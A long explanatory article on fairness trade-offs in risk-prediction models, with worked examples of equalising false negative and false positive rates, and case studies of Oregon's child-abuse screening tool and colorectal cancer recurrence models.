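Groups A and B keep their base rates of 40 and 20 per cent. In both groups d is 1.5, so the score ranks their members equally well. The agency flags everyone whose risk is at least 40 per cent.

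A person's risk depends on the score, s, and on the group's base rate, p:

odds of the outcome = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(ds − d²/2)

At a score of 0.75, halfway between 0 and d, the multiplier on the right is 1, so a person's risk equals the base rate. Group A's base rate is 40 per cent, so a risk cut-off of 40 per cent falls at a score of 0.75. In Group B, the odds have to rise from 0.25 to 0.67 to reach the same risk, which takes a score of 1.40. The same risk cut-off therefore corresponds to a different score in each group.

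| | Group A | Group B, cut-off at 40% risk | Group B, FNR matched to Group A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score flagged | 0.75 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Risk at that score | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| FNR | 22.7% | 46.2% | 22.7% |
| FPR | 22.7% | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Precision | 69% | 63% | 46% |
| Flagged per 1,000 people | 445 | 172 | 336 |

Group B starts with the higher FNR and the lower FPR, so lowering its cut-off narrows both gaps. Because the groups share one curve, both gaps close at the same point. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and point out that an agency can then reach equalised odds with one fixed threshold per group.

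Equalising false negative rates lowers precision in Group B. The agency flags 164 more people in every 1,000 members of Group B, and only 47 of them have the outcome. Now 69 per cent of the people flagged in Group A have the outcome, compared with 46 per cent in Group B. The agency also flags members of Group B at 20 per cent risk but not members of Group A at 39 per cent.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to this kind of treatment in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that everyone should face the same cut-off, set at the risk where the benefits of flagging one more person equal the drawbacks. In their example from Broward County, the base rates of rearrest for violent crime were 21 per cent for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white defendants. Their own model had almost equal AUCs for the two groups, 0.76 and 0.75, yet Black defendants had a much higher FPR.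 If 25 per cent risk were the best cut-off for everyone, equalising the FPRs would mean detaining white defendants from 17 per cent risk and Black defendants only from 31 per cent. (The paper attaches these two numbers to the wrong groups.) The argument depends on accurate risk estimates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased outcome labels perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field.

Matching the FNRs at 22.7 per cent also requires more places. If each group has 1,000 members and the agency can still flag only 617 people, as it did originally, it has to raise Group A's cut-off and lower Group B's. Both groups then have a cut-off of about 1.04, an FNR of 32 per cent and an FPR of 15 per cent. The agency reaches 28 more people with the outcome in Group B and 38 fewer in Group A, which reduces the total from 417 to 407.

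Equalising the shares flagged would move Group B further along the curve. The agency would have to lower that group's cut-off to 0.41 to flag 445 people per 1,000 there as well. Group B's FNR would drop to 14 per cent and its FPR would rise to 34 per cent, so both gaps would reappear in the opposite direction. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, found a similar reversal in models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Without a fairness constraint, recall was higher for men than for women, by 17 points in a logistic regression and 9 points in a small neural network. With a constraint that roughly halved the gap in shares flagged, recall was higher for women, by 3 points in the regression and 9 points in the network. These are averages of only three runs that varied a good deal, so the 3-point reversal could be noise.

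A simulation by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, gave results similar to Example 1. The two groups had base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. With a single cut-off at 50 per cent risk, their FNRs were 28 and 53 per cent and their FPRs were 27 and 9 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 30 per cent risk in the group with the lower base rate brought both of that group's error rates to about 27 per cent. The group's precision fell from 69 to 54 per cent, and overall accuracy fell from 75 to 73 per cent.

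Hospital data suggest that the pattern is common, at least in medical imaging. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays, each with one threshold for all patients. In the hospital with the most detailed data on race, FPRs differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models, but the AUC did not differ significantly in any. The group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest recall in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. A second hospital provided weaker support, with 48 such models compared with 39 expected by chance.

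Among patients under 40 in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the median FPR was 13 per cent for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 per cent for white patients, and median recall was 50 and 70 per cent respectively. If scores are normally distributed, these rates imply a d of about 1.1 in both groups, so lowering the threshold for Hispanic or Latino patients until their recall reached 70 per cent would raise their FPR to about 27 per cent and almost close the gap. This calculation treats medians over many models as if they came from one. Lotfinia and colleagues did not try new thresholds, and their tests could easily have missed moderate differences in ranking. In the hospital with the clearest result, the typical AUC difference was 0.060, and a difference had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant.

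### Example 2: the same thresholds, different curves

The value of d is 2 in Group C and 1 in Group D. The score therefore ranks members of Group D less well, perhaps because the agency holds fewer records about them. Both groups have a threshold of 1.

The FPR depends only on the scores of people without the outcome. These scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the FPR is 15.9 per cent in each. An auditor who checks only FPR parity would pass the model, even though the FNR is 15.9 per cent in Group C and 50 per cent in Group D.

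To bring Group D's FNR down to 15.9 per cent, the agency has to lower its threshold from 1 to 0. Among people in Group D who don't have the outcome, half score above 0, so the group's FPR rises to 50 per cent. The FPR gap grows from zero to 34.1 percentage points. The agency now correctly flags 34 more of every 100 people in Group D who have the outcome, and wrongly flags 34 more of every 100 who don't.

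It could instead leave Group D's threshold unchanged and raise Group C's to 2, which makes the FNR 50 per cent in both groups. Group C's FPR drops to 2.3 per cent, leaving an FPR gap of 13.6 points. The FNRs can also be equalised at any value in between.

| FNR in both groups | Threshold, Group C | Threshold, Group D | FPR, Group C | FPR, Group D | FPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.9% | 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
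| 30.9% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 points |
| 50.0% | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |

The FPR gaps in this example would be the same whether the groups' base rates were equal or far apart. No pair of thresholds in the table removes the gap, because Group D's curve lies to the right of Group C's at every recall between 0 and 100 per cent.

### Reaching parity by missing more people

All three rows of the table satisfy FNR parity, but they affect people very differently. In the top row, the agency finds more people in Group D. In the bottom row, it finds nobody new and misses 34 more of every 100 people with the outcome in Group C. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the bottom-row approach levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Developers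 can relabel some Black patients from low to high risk, which leads to extra scans but catches more cancers. If a gap remains, they can also relabel some white patients from high to low risk. This improves the fairness measure, but no Black patient benefits, and some white patients' cancers go untreated.

Auditing only the gaps between groups can favour levelling down. In Example 2, the bottom row has the most missed people and the smallest FPR gap in percentage points. It also has the largest gap as a ratio, with Group D's FPR seven times Group C's, compared with about three times in the top row. An agency can't tell from either figure how many people it missed, so it needs each group's rates before and after the change.

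Levelling down can happen even if nobody intends it. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most methods search for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness condition. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the prediction was uncertain, and every group contains people with uncertain predictions. The methods therefore flag more of these people in the group with low recall and fewer in the group with high recall.

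The normal model shows the same effect. Suppose Groups C and D are equal in size and half of each has the outcome. Without a fairness condition, the most accurate thresholds give FNRs of 15.9 per cent in Group C and 30.9 per cent in Group D. The most accurate thresholds that equalise the FNRs give both groups a rate of 21.4 per cent. More than a third of the reduction in the FNR gap comes from missing more people in Group C. Equalising the FNRs also doubles the FPR gap, from 15 to 30 percentage points.

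Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that it improved the figures for one group and worsened them for the other. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) measures how much each of these changes contributes to narrowing the FNR gap when developers use reweighting, which gives some records more influence than others during training. A rise in the FNR of the group with the higher base rate accounted for 74 per cent of the reduction in the gap when that group was the smaller one, 42 per cent when the groups were the same size, and 15 per cent when it was the larger one.

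Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise a loss to the better-served group as levelling down only when it does nothing for the other group. In the version of Example 1 with 617 places, the agency misses 38 more people in Group A but frees places for Group B, so it is deciding how to share a scarce service. Where places are not the constraint, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. In Example 2, a minimum recall of 84 per cent would leave Group C unchanged and lower Group D's threshold to 0. It would also leave the full FPR gap of 34 points, so an agency should choose it only if it can defend that many false positives in Group D.

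### Equalising both rates with a lottery

In Example 2, the curves for Groups C and D meet only where the agency flags everyone or no one, so no other pair of thresholds gives the two groups the same FNR and the same FPR. Hardt and colleagues showed that an agency can still reach equalised odds if it makes some decisions at random.

One way to achieve equalised odds is to set two thresholds for each group. People above the upper threshold are flagged, people below the lower one are not, and those in between are flagged at random with a fixed probability. The group's error rates are then a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, so they lie on the straight line between two points of its ROC curve. By choosing the thresholds and the probability, an agency can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal that represents guessing. Equalised odds requires every group to be at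 the same point, and the best points that all groups can reach lie on whichever group's curve is lowest.

Suppose the agency keeps Group D at its original threshold, with an FNR of 50 per cent and an FPR of 15.9 per cent, and wants the same rates in Group C. In the simplest version, nobody reaches the upper threshold. With the lower threshold at 0.54, 92.8 per cent of the people in Group C with the outcome and 29.4 per cent of those without it are eligible for a flag. The agency then flags 54 per cent of those eligible at random, which gives Group C the same FNR and FPR as Group D.

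Group C started with the same FPR and an FNR of 15.9 per cent. The agency now misses 34 more of every 100 people in Group C who have the outcome, and neither group has fewer false positives. With the lottery, someone with a very high score can also go unflagged while someone with a much lower score is flagged. If scores are fine-grained enough, FNR parity alone requires no lottery, because one fixed threshold per group can achieve it.

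Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 people's credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by equalising error rates across races. FNR parity here means that reliable borrowers of every race have the same chance of a loan. A lender that applied one threshold to everyone would earn 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8 per cent under FNR parity and 80.2 per cent under equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues write that equalised odds "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

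Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in lenders losing money on poor predictions, because the losses give lenders a reason to collect better data about the groups they predict badly. The argument is reasonable for lenders, which pay for their own mistakes, but weaker for hospitals and public agencies, where much of the harm falls on patients or families who go without help. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a finished model only when better data and better predictors are no longer an option.

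*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports that, on a variety of datasets, simple adjustment of a model's output after training matched or beat every other method in its comparison, including training with a fairness condition built in.

### Keeping the scores calibrated

Some agencies give officials the scores themselves and want those scores to stay calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated scores cannot equalise both error rates unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved that calibrated scores can still satisfy one error-rate constraint, but not two.

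The proof uses generalised error rates, which restate the two balance conditions in that theorem. The generalised FPR is the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalised FNR is one minus the average score of people with it. Calibration fixes the ratio of the two:

generalised FNR / generalised FPR = (1 − p)/p

The ratio is 1.5 in Group A and 4 in Group B. On a plot of one rate against the other, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line that runs from perfect prediction to a useless score that gives every member the group's base rate. The two lines have different slopes, so they meet only at perfect prediction.

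After FNRs are equalised, base rates completely determine the remaining FPR gap when the error rates are averaged over calibrated scores, whereas the gap for flags did not depend on base rates. An agency that sets thresholds can let precision differ between groups, but calibration rules out the equivalent adjustment to the scores.

Calibration also limits how an agency can reach even one kind of parity, because both error rates rise or fall together along a group's line. If the agency can't improve its predictions for the group with the higher generalised FNR, it has to make them worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of a random share of that other group with the group's base rate.

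Suppose the generalised FNR is 30 per cent in Group A and 50 per cent in Group B, so their generalised FPRs are 20 and 12.5 per cent. A useless score, which gives every member of Group A 0.4 whatever their records show, would have a generalised FNR of 60 per cent. To match Group B, the agency must raise Group A's FNR by 20 of the 30 points between 30 and 60 per cent, so it gives the useless score to two thirds of Group A's members. Group A's generalised FPR rises to 33.3 per cent, and the FPR gap grows from 7.5 to 20.8 points.

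Pleiss and colleagues also found, in income data, that equalising the generalised FNRs of women and men widened the FPR gap. They write that equalising one rate "will necessarily increase disparity" in the other, which is too strong. If Group A had a generalised FNR of 50 per cent and Group B one of 40 per cent, the agency would withhold information about Group B to equalise them, and the FPR gap would shrink from 23.3 to 20.8 points. The gap widens when the group with the lower generalised FNR already has the higher generalised FPR.

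Sometimes a calibrated score cannot equalise even one error rate. When Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the generalised FPRs of COMPAS scores, white defendants would have needed a score worse than one that gives everyone in the group the group's base rate, and no calibrated score is that bad. They conclude that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. They also accept that most practitioners would object to randomly withholding information in health care or criminal justice.

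This result restricts the scores, and an agency that only needs equal error rates among its flags has more freedom. In Example 1, the risks were calibrated, and cut-offs at 40 and 20 per cent equalised both error rates without changing anyone's score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a developer can also design calibrated scores so that a rational official who ignores group membership still makes decisions with equal error rates. But some of those decisions differ from the ones the full data would support.

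## Oregon's child-welfare screening tool: both gaps narrowed

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Oregon's child abuse hotline, a screener decides whether Child Protective Services should investigate. In 2018 screeners sent 51 per cent of 85,974 reports for investigation. Their decisions only weakly separated high-risk from low-risk cases. Over two years, the authorities removed a child from home after 13 per cent of the reports that screeners sent on and 8 per cent of those they closed. These figures come from a November 2019 account by the Oregon Department of Human Services (Oregon DHS) of its Safety at Screening tool, a risk model built to help screeners decide.

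The agency adapted the tool from one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Only 11 screeners used it in the first months after its launch in December 2018, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, but about 90 per cent of screeners had access by the following July.

### What the screeners saw

The tool used two models to make separate predictions about each child named in a report. The first estimated the probability that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years if the report was investigated, and was trained only on past reports that had been investigated. The second estimated the probability that the child would appear in a later investigated report if the screener closed this one, and was trained only on past reports that screeners had closed.

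Both models used more than 180 variables from child-welfare records, including the allegations, earlier reports and the child's race. Oregon DHS argued that leaving race out would not remove bias from the data, because other variables can stand in for race. For instance, if children of one race tend to have more earlier reports, the number of reports partly reveals a child's race.

The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 meant above-average risk. Screeners saw the scores only after entering the details of the report. They confirmed that they had reviewed the scores, then made the decision. The agency chose a coarse scale because it feared that screeners might apply their own cut-offs to a scale from 1 to 100, such as 40 for girls and 50 for boys.

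For the removal model, a test on past reports about 144,166 children gave these results:

| Removal score | Share of children | Later removed from home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3% | 55% |
| 3 | 21% | 16% |
| 2 | 61% | 3% |
| 1 | 15% | 1% |

With a score of 3 or 4 counted as a flag, the model had an FNR of 29 per cent and an FPR of 21 per cent. The screeners' decisions about the same children give an FNR of about 31 per cent and an FPR of about 45 per cent. The model missed about as many removals as the screeners did while flagging roughly half as many children, though the comparison is a little unfair to the screeners, who have reasons to investigate other than the risk of removal.

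### Why the agency chose equalised odds

Oregon DHS found that error rates differed between racial and ethnic groups, "often drastically", and decided to correct the differences. It chose equalised odds, which it calls error rate balance, over FNR parity, FPR parity, predictive parity and demographic parity. Its stated reason is that equalised odds takes account of both possible outcomes, while the alternatives consider one or neither.

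*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (Purdy and Glass, 2020), by two of the agency's researchers, makes a fuller case for a related tool, which predicts whether a foster child who goes back to their parents will return to care within a year. With a working group that included caseworkers, foster parents, and current and former foster youth, the researchers compared nine fairness measures.

They accept that equalising a single error rate may be enough for loans or university places, where every applicant can be assumed to want the same result. In child welfare, some children are better off at home and others in care, so a mistake in either direction can harm the child. They reject demographic parity because an agency could satisfy it by choosing carefully which children to send home in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it sent home the same share of each group.

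Calibration was harder to dismiss, but Purdy and Glass rejected it because they wanted a measure that discourages a model from using race as a proxy for the outcome. They acknowledge that the same score then stands for different risks in different groups, and that staff may start to consider race when they read it. They propose to address this by training staff. That is a weak safeguard for a scoring system whose four levels were meant to stop staff from applying their own cut-offs to each group.

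### A threshold for each group

The agency left the models alone and changed the thresholds that turn probabilities into scores. An optimisation procedure searched for a separate set of thresholds for each group, with three aims:

- more balanced error rates between all the groups
- continued high predictive performance
- thresholds close to the original ones

To measure balance, the agency compared every pair of groups. Four groups make six pairs, and each pair has an FNR ratio and an FPR ratio, which gives twelve ratios. Each ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger, so it lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means equality. The balance measure is the smallest of the twelve. If one group's FPR is 20 per cent and another's is 40, the measure can't exceed 0.5, however close the other rates are. Purdy and Glass defend using the minimum instead of an average or median because raising the smallest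 ratio to an acceptable level guarantees that the other eleven are at least as high.

The method in their paper is a later improvement on the one the agency used for the screening tool, but it shows how such aims can be traded against each other. For each threshold, the computer minimises:

(1 − w) × (1 − balance) + w × (share of children whose score changes)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At w = 1 the groups keep their common threshold, and at w = 0 only balance counts. Purdy and Glass tried 101 values of w, each on 200 random samples of the data, then picked the values that gave the best balance. Fewer than 5 per cent of scores changed. They ruled out the lottery that Hardt and colleagues use to reach exact equality, because the people they consulted would not accept a child's score depending on chance. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, and they warn that the tool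 may therefore perform worse in use than in their tests.

### Results for the four groups

Oregon DHS published the error rates by group under four codes, BL, HS, NV and WA, but did not define them. In the paper by Purdy and Glass, BL means Black, and NV means Native American or eligible under the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law on custody cases involving Native American children. HS presumably means Hispanic. WA must include white children, since no other code could, and may also include Asian children.

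The overall rates match those of the removal model when a score of 3 or 4 counts as a flag.

| Group | FNR before | FNR after | FPR before | FPR after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BL | 36% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
| HS | 29% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| NV | 24% | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| WA | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Overall | 33% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

The gap between the highest and lowest FNR fell from 12 points to 3, and the same gap for FPR fell from 19 points to 7. The balance measure rose from 0.43 to 0.76. An FPR ratio determined the measure both times, first between BL and NV and then between WA and NV, so the published figure doesn't reflect how much the FNR gap shrank.

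Narrowing the gaps raised one kind of error and lowered the other in each of the four groups. In the NV group, the model missed 6 more of every 100 children whom the authorities later removed, and wrongly flagged 7 fewer of every 100 whom they did not. In the other three groups, it missed fewer children and wrongly flagged more. This shift was largest for Black children, for whom the model caught 7 more of every 100 who were later removed and wrongly flagged 6 more of every 100 who stayed at home.

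Whether the NV group gained or lost depends on how one weighs an unneeded investigation against missing a child in danger, and on whether those removals were justified. In *Relative Rate Index of Disparities in Child Welfare Decision Points*, Fritsch (2018), an analyst in the same office, counted decisions over five years and found that disparities were largest and most numerous for Native American children. After caseworkers confirmed abuse or neglect, 48 per cent of Native American children entered foster care, compared with 37 per cent of white children. If some of those removals were unnecessary, some of the children the model "missed" were not in danger.

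The correction increased the number of flags overall. Among the 144,166 children in the test, the FNR fell by 4 points, which means about 400 more removals caught, and the FPR rose by 4 points, which means about 5,400 more children wrongly flagged. These numbers are rough because the published rates are rounded, but they imply roughly 13 more false positives for each extra removal caught. The agency called this a "minimal tradeoff in predictive performance", citing a fall in the removal model's accuracy from 81 to 79 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7 per cent of the children were later removed, so a model that flagged nobody would have been 93 per cent accurate.

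The balance measure does not reflect this increase because it depends only on ratios. If the agency had changed only the NV threshold, the measure would have reached about 0.56 (15 divided by 27). The rest of the improvement required higher false positive rates in the other groups.

Error rates that are equal among reported children can also be unequal among all children. Fritsch found that, relative to their numbers in the population, Black children were the subject of 84 per cent more hotline reports than white children. So with similar FPRs per report, a Black child in Oregon was still much more likely than a white child to be wrongly flagged, and the correction raised the Black FPR from 15 to 21 per cent.

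### Why both gaps could shrink

Before the correction, the four groups ranked BL, WA, HS, NV from highest to lowest FNR, and in the reverse order for FPR. In every pair, the group with the higher FNR therefore had the lower FPR, and when groups differ in this way, threshold changes narrow both gaps at first. The agency raised the threshold for NV and lowered it for the others, and each change brought that group's FNR and FPR closer to those of the other groups.

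Base rates probably explain much of the groups' original order by FPR. Fritsch counted 5.9 foster care entries per 100 reports for Native American children, 5.3 for Hispanic, 4.3 for white and 3.8 for Black children. The original FPRs follow the same order, as expected when every group has the same threshold. The match is only suggestive, because Fritsch counted a child of two races under both, and entries per report are not quite the outcome the model predicted.

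Base rates can't explain the gap that remained. After the correction, the NV group had the highest FPR, at 27 per cent, and by a small margin the highest FNR, so its ROC curve must be worse than the others' in this range. In the bell-curve model of scores used earlier, d is about 1.1 for NV and 1.4 for each of the other groups. These values are nearly the same before and after the correction, as one would expect if the agency only moved each group along its own curve.

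These curves suggest what else the agency could have chosen. With the FNR at 30 per cent in every group, the FPR would be about 27 per cent for NV and 19 per cent for the others. With the FPR at 21 per cent in every group, the FNR would be about 37 per cent for NV and 28 per cent for the others. Raising the NV threshold further would have increased the balance measure to about 0.80, but with an FNR of 34 per cent in that group. The agency may not have done this because it aimed to stay close to the original thresholds. Better predictions for Native American children would have reduced the remaining gap without that higher FNR.

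The foster care tool shows that a higher balance measure does not guarantee that both gaps shrink. At its middle threshold, the FPR was 34 per cent for Black children and 21 per cent for a combined group of Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children, while the FNRs were 35 and 38 per cent. The correction cut the FPR gap from 13 points to 4. But the FNR rose to 38 per cent for Black children and fell to 32 per cent for the other group, so the FNR gap changed sign and doubled from 3 points to 6. Purdy and Glass report that the balance measure rose from 0.61 to 0.82 at this threshold because the FPR ratio had been the worst of the twelve ratios.

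The agency lowered the threshold for Black children in the screening tool, where they had the lowest FPR, and raised it in the foster care tool, where they had the highest.

### The end of the tool

All of these error rates come from scoring old reports, and it is much less clear how the tool affected screeners' decisions. Oregon DHS expected that by the end of 2019 screeners would investigate fewer low-risk reports and placements of children of colour would become less disproportionate. But it was also merging its local hotlines into one, and it hired about 70 per cent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. The agency acknowledged that the effect of any one change might be hard to identify.

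On 19 May 2022 the agency's deputy director emailed staff that the hotline would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision followed "extensive analysis" and was meant to reduce disparities in the state's choice of families to investigate. A spokesman would not say which disparities had influenced the decision. A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the Allegheny tool had initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children.

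The spokesman denied any connection with that coverage and denied that the agency was dropping the tool because of biased results, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm*. He said Oregon was adopting a new process, Structured Decision Making, which relies on information specific to each family, so a risk score based on aggregate data did not fit. The timing partly supports his explanation, since the agency had been working on the new process with its developer, Evident Change, since 2020, but it doesn't show whether the agency was satisfied with the correction. Ho and Burke reported that the foster care tool was already on hold by then because of inadequate data.

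Structured Decision Making gives screeners definitions and examples of what counts as an allegation of abuse, based on state law, and helps them decide how quickly to respond. Kristen Khamnohack, a manager at the hotline, told partner organisations that 12 states had adopted the Structured Decision Making screening tool or prepared to do so within five years. Oregon's screeners have used it since August 2022. Oregon DHS's *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024* states that the agency expects more consistent decisions to reduce racial disparity, and that the agency planned to introduce a revised version of the tool in early 2026.

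In 2024 screeners sent 46,483 of 96,216 reports for investigation, or 48 per cent, slightly less than in 2018. Under the new process, screeners still either send a report for investigation or close it, so the agency could use those decisions to calculate false negative and false positive rates for each group and compare them with the rates it published in 2019.

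## Surveillance after colorectal cancer: one gap closed and the other grew

Colorectal cancer sometimes comes back after surgery, so doctors check patients for years with scans, blood tests and colonoscopies. A risk model can help them decide who needs closer surveillance. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) compared four such models in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. The model with the smallest FNR gap had the largest FPR gap, whereas Oregon's correction had narrowed both gaps.

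### Four models and one cut-off

Khor and colleagues used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which provides health insurance and care. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8 per cent of Black patients, 13.0 per cent of Hispanic patients, 12.5 per cent of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5 per cent of white patients.

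All four models estimated the three-year risk of recurrence from clinical details such as the stage of the cancer. They differed in how they used race and ethnicity:

- The race-neutral model left them out.
- The race-sensitive model included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model let them change the effect of every other variable.
- The race-stratified approach fitted a separate model to each of the four groups.

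Khor and colleagues flagged any patient with an estimated recurrence risk of 5 per cent or more, whatever the patient's group. They chose such a low cut-off because they judged that missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. Roughly three quarters of patients were above it. The race-neutral model missed 7 per cent of recurrences and flagged 68 per cent of the patients who had none. The comparison used only old records and did not affect anyone's care.

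### How far the gaps moved

Each gap below is the highest of the four groups' rates minus the lowest, in percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Model | FNR gap | FPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race-neutral | 8.9 (4.6 to 17.4) | 5.6 (2.8 to 12) |
| Race-sensitive | 7.6 (4.0 to 14.4) | 17.8 (13.4 to 22.1) |
| Interaction | 2.6 (1.8 to 12.8) | 18.9 (16.1 to 23.6) |
| Race-stratified | 1.2 (1.7 to 13.1) | 24.1 (21.1 to 27.3) |

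The growth in the FPR gap is well supported, since the interval for the race-neutral model ends at 12 points and the one for the race-stratified model starts at 21.1. The fall in the FNR gap is much less certain, because the two models' intervals for that gap overlap between 4.6 and 13.1 points. An interval for the change in each gap would be a better test, because both models scored the same patients, but Khor and colleagues did not publish one.

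The estimate of 1.2 lies outside the last FNR interval. This looks like a misprint, but Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) describe a likely cause in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Random error pushes some groups' rates up and others' down, so the highest rate minus the lowest tends to overstate the true gap. Khor and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same patients, and each new sample adds more random error.

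The study included only about 470 recurrences, about 60 of them among Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. If the true FNR were 8.5 per cent in all four groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest rates. The observed gap of 1.2 points was therefore partly luck, and a new sample would probably show a larger one. An interval above zero doesn't prove that a gap exists, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative.

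### Why the false positive gap grew

Under the race-neutral model, Hispanic patients had the highest FNR (12.0 per cent) and the highest FPR (70.0 per cent). White patients had an FNR of 3.1 per cent and an FPR of 69.1 per cent. The AUC was 0.72 for Hispanic patients and 0.76 for white patients, although the intervals overlap. When one group has higher rates of both errors, matching the FNRs widens the FPR gap.

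Khor and colleagues kept the cut-off at 5 per cent throughout, but adding race to the model changed the estimated risks, which has much the same effect as moving the cut-off. Suppose adding race multiplies every Hispanic patient's estimated risk by 1.3. A patient at 4 per cent moves to 5.2 per cent and is flagged, but the order of patients within the group stays the same. The hospital would flag the same people if it left race out and lowered the cut-off for Hispanic patients to about 3.8 per cent. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that adding race and ethnicity changed the AUC by only 0.003 among both Black and Hispanic women, which fits this account.

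Under the race-sensitive model, Hispanic patients' FNR fell to 9.2 per cent and their FPR rose to 75.7 per cent. In the bell-curve model of scores, d is 0.65 before the change and 0.63 after, so the group moved along almost the same ROC curve.

Fitting a separate model to each group also changes how patients rank. The Hispanic model was trained on only about 120 recurrences, and its AUC fell to 0.68. The FNR for Hispanic patients dropped to 8.3 per cent, but the FPR rose to 85.7 per cent. Lowering the race-neutral model's threshold would have given the same FNR with an FPR of about 77 per cent. By this estimate, about 7 points of the 16-point rise in FPR came from catching more recurrences and about 9 from the poorer ranking.

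A hospital could also have equalised the FNRs without missing more recurrences among white patients. On the same curve, matching white patients' FNR of 3.1 per cent would require an FPR of about 89 per cent for Hispanic patients, about 20 points higher than for white patients. These estimates are rough because they are based on about 7 missed recurrences among white patients and 15 among Hispanic patients.

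The same starting pattern appears in *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models*, which tested a model of emergency patients' need for social services. Recall was 36 per cent for Hispanic patients and 70 per cent for white patients, while the FPRs were 32 and 30 per cent. The AUCs were 0.60 and 0.77. Lowering the threshold for Hispanic patients until recall matched would raise their FPR to between 57 and 67 per cent, depending on whether one fits the bell curves to the AUC or to the error rates. The FPR gap would therefore grow from 2 points to roughly 30, though the sample had only 203 Hispanic patients.

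### The change in numbers of patients

Multiplying each group's size by its recurrence rate gives the approximate number of patients these percentages represent. The table shows the effect of replacing the race-neutral model with the race-stratified one.

| Group | Patients | FNR | FPR | Recurrences missed | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2,249 | 3.1% → 8.4% | 69.1% → 61.6% | 11 more | 153 fewer |
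| Black | 554 | 8.3% → 8.3% | 65.0% → 69.0% | no change | 19 more |
| Hispanic | 937 | 12.0% → 8.3% | 70.0% → 85.7% | 4 or 5 fewer | 128 more |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 10.0% → 9.5% | 64.4% → 70.6% | less than 1 fewer | 27 more |

The counts are approximate because some patients' follow-up ended before three years. For example, the published precision for Hispanic patients implies a base rate closer to 14 than 13 per cent, but using that rate would hardly change their row.

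Nearly 60 per cent of the reduction in the FNR gap between white and Hispanic patients came from missing more recurrences among white patients. Across all four groups, the race-stratified model missed 6 or 7 more recurrences and wrongly flagged about 20 more people. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but neither is evidence that the smaller FNR gap came with better predictions.

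### Whether the extra false positives matter

A cut-off of 5 per cent implies that catching one recurrence justifies up to 19 unnecessary courses of surveillance, because 19 of every 20 patients at exactly 5 per cent risk will have no recurrence. For Hispanic patients, the race-stratified model added about 28 false positives for every extra recurrence it caught, which is more than even this cut-off justifies.

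Net benefit applies the exchange rate to all of a model's flags. Khor and colleagues report a standardised version, in which a perfect model scores 100 per cent:

net benefit = recall − FPR × [(1 − p)/p] × [t/(1 − t)]

Here p is the group's base rate and t is the cut-off, so t/(1 − t) is 1/19.

| Policy | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
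| Race-neutral | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Race-sensitive | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Interaction | 60.4% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Race-stratified | 61.1% | 71.4% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Flag everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

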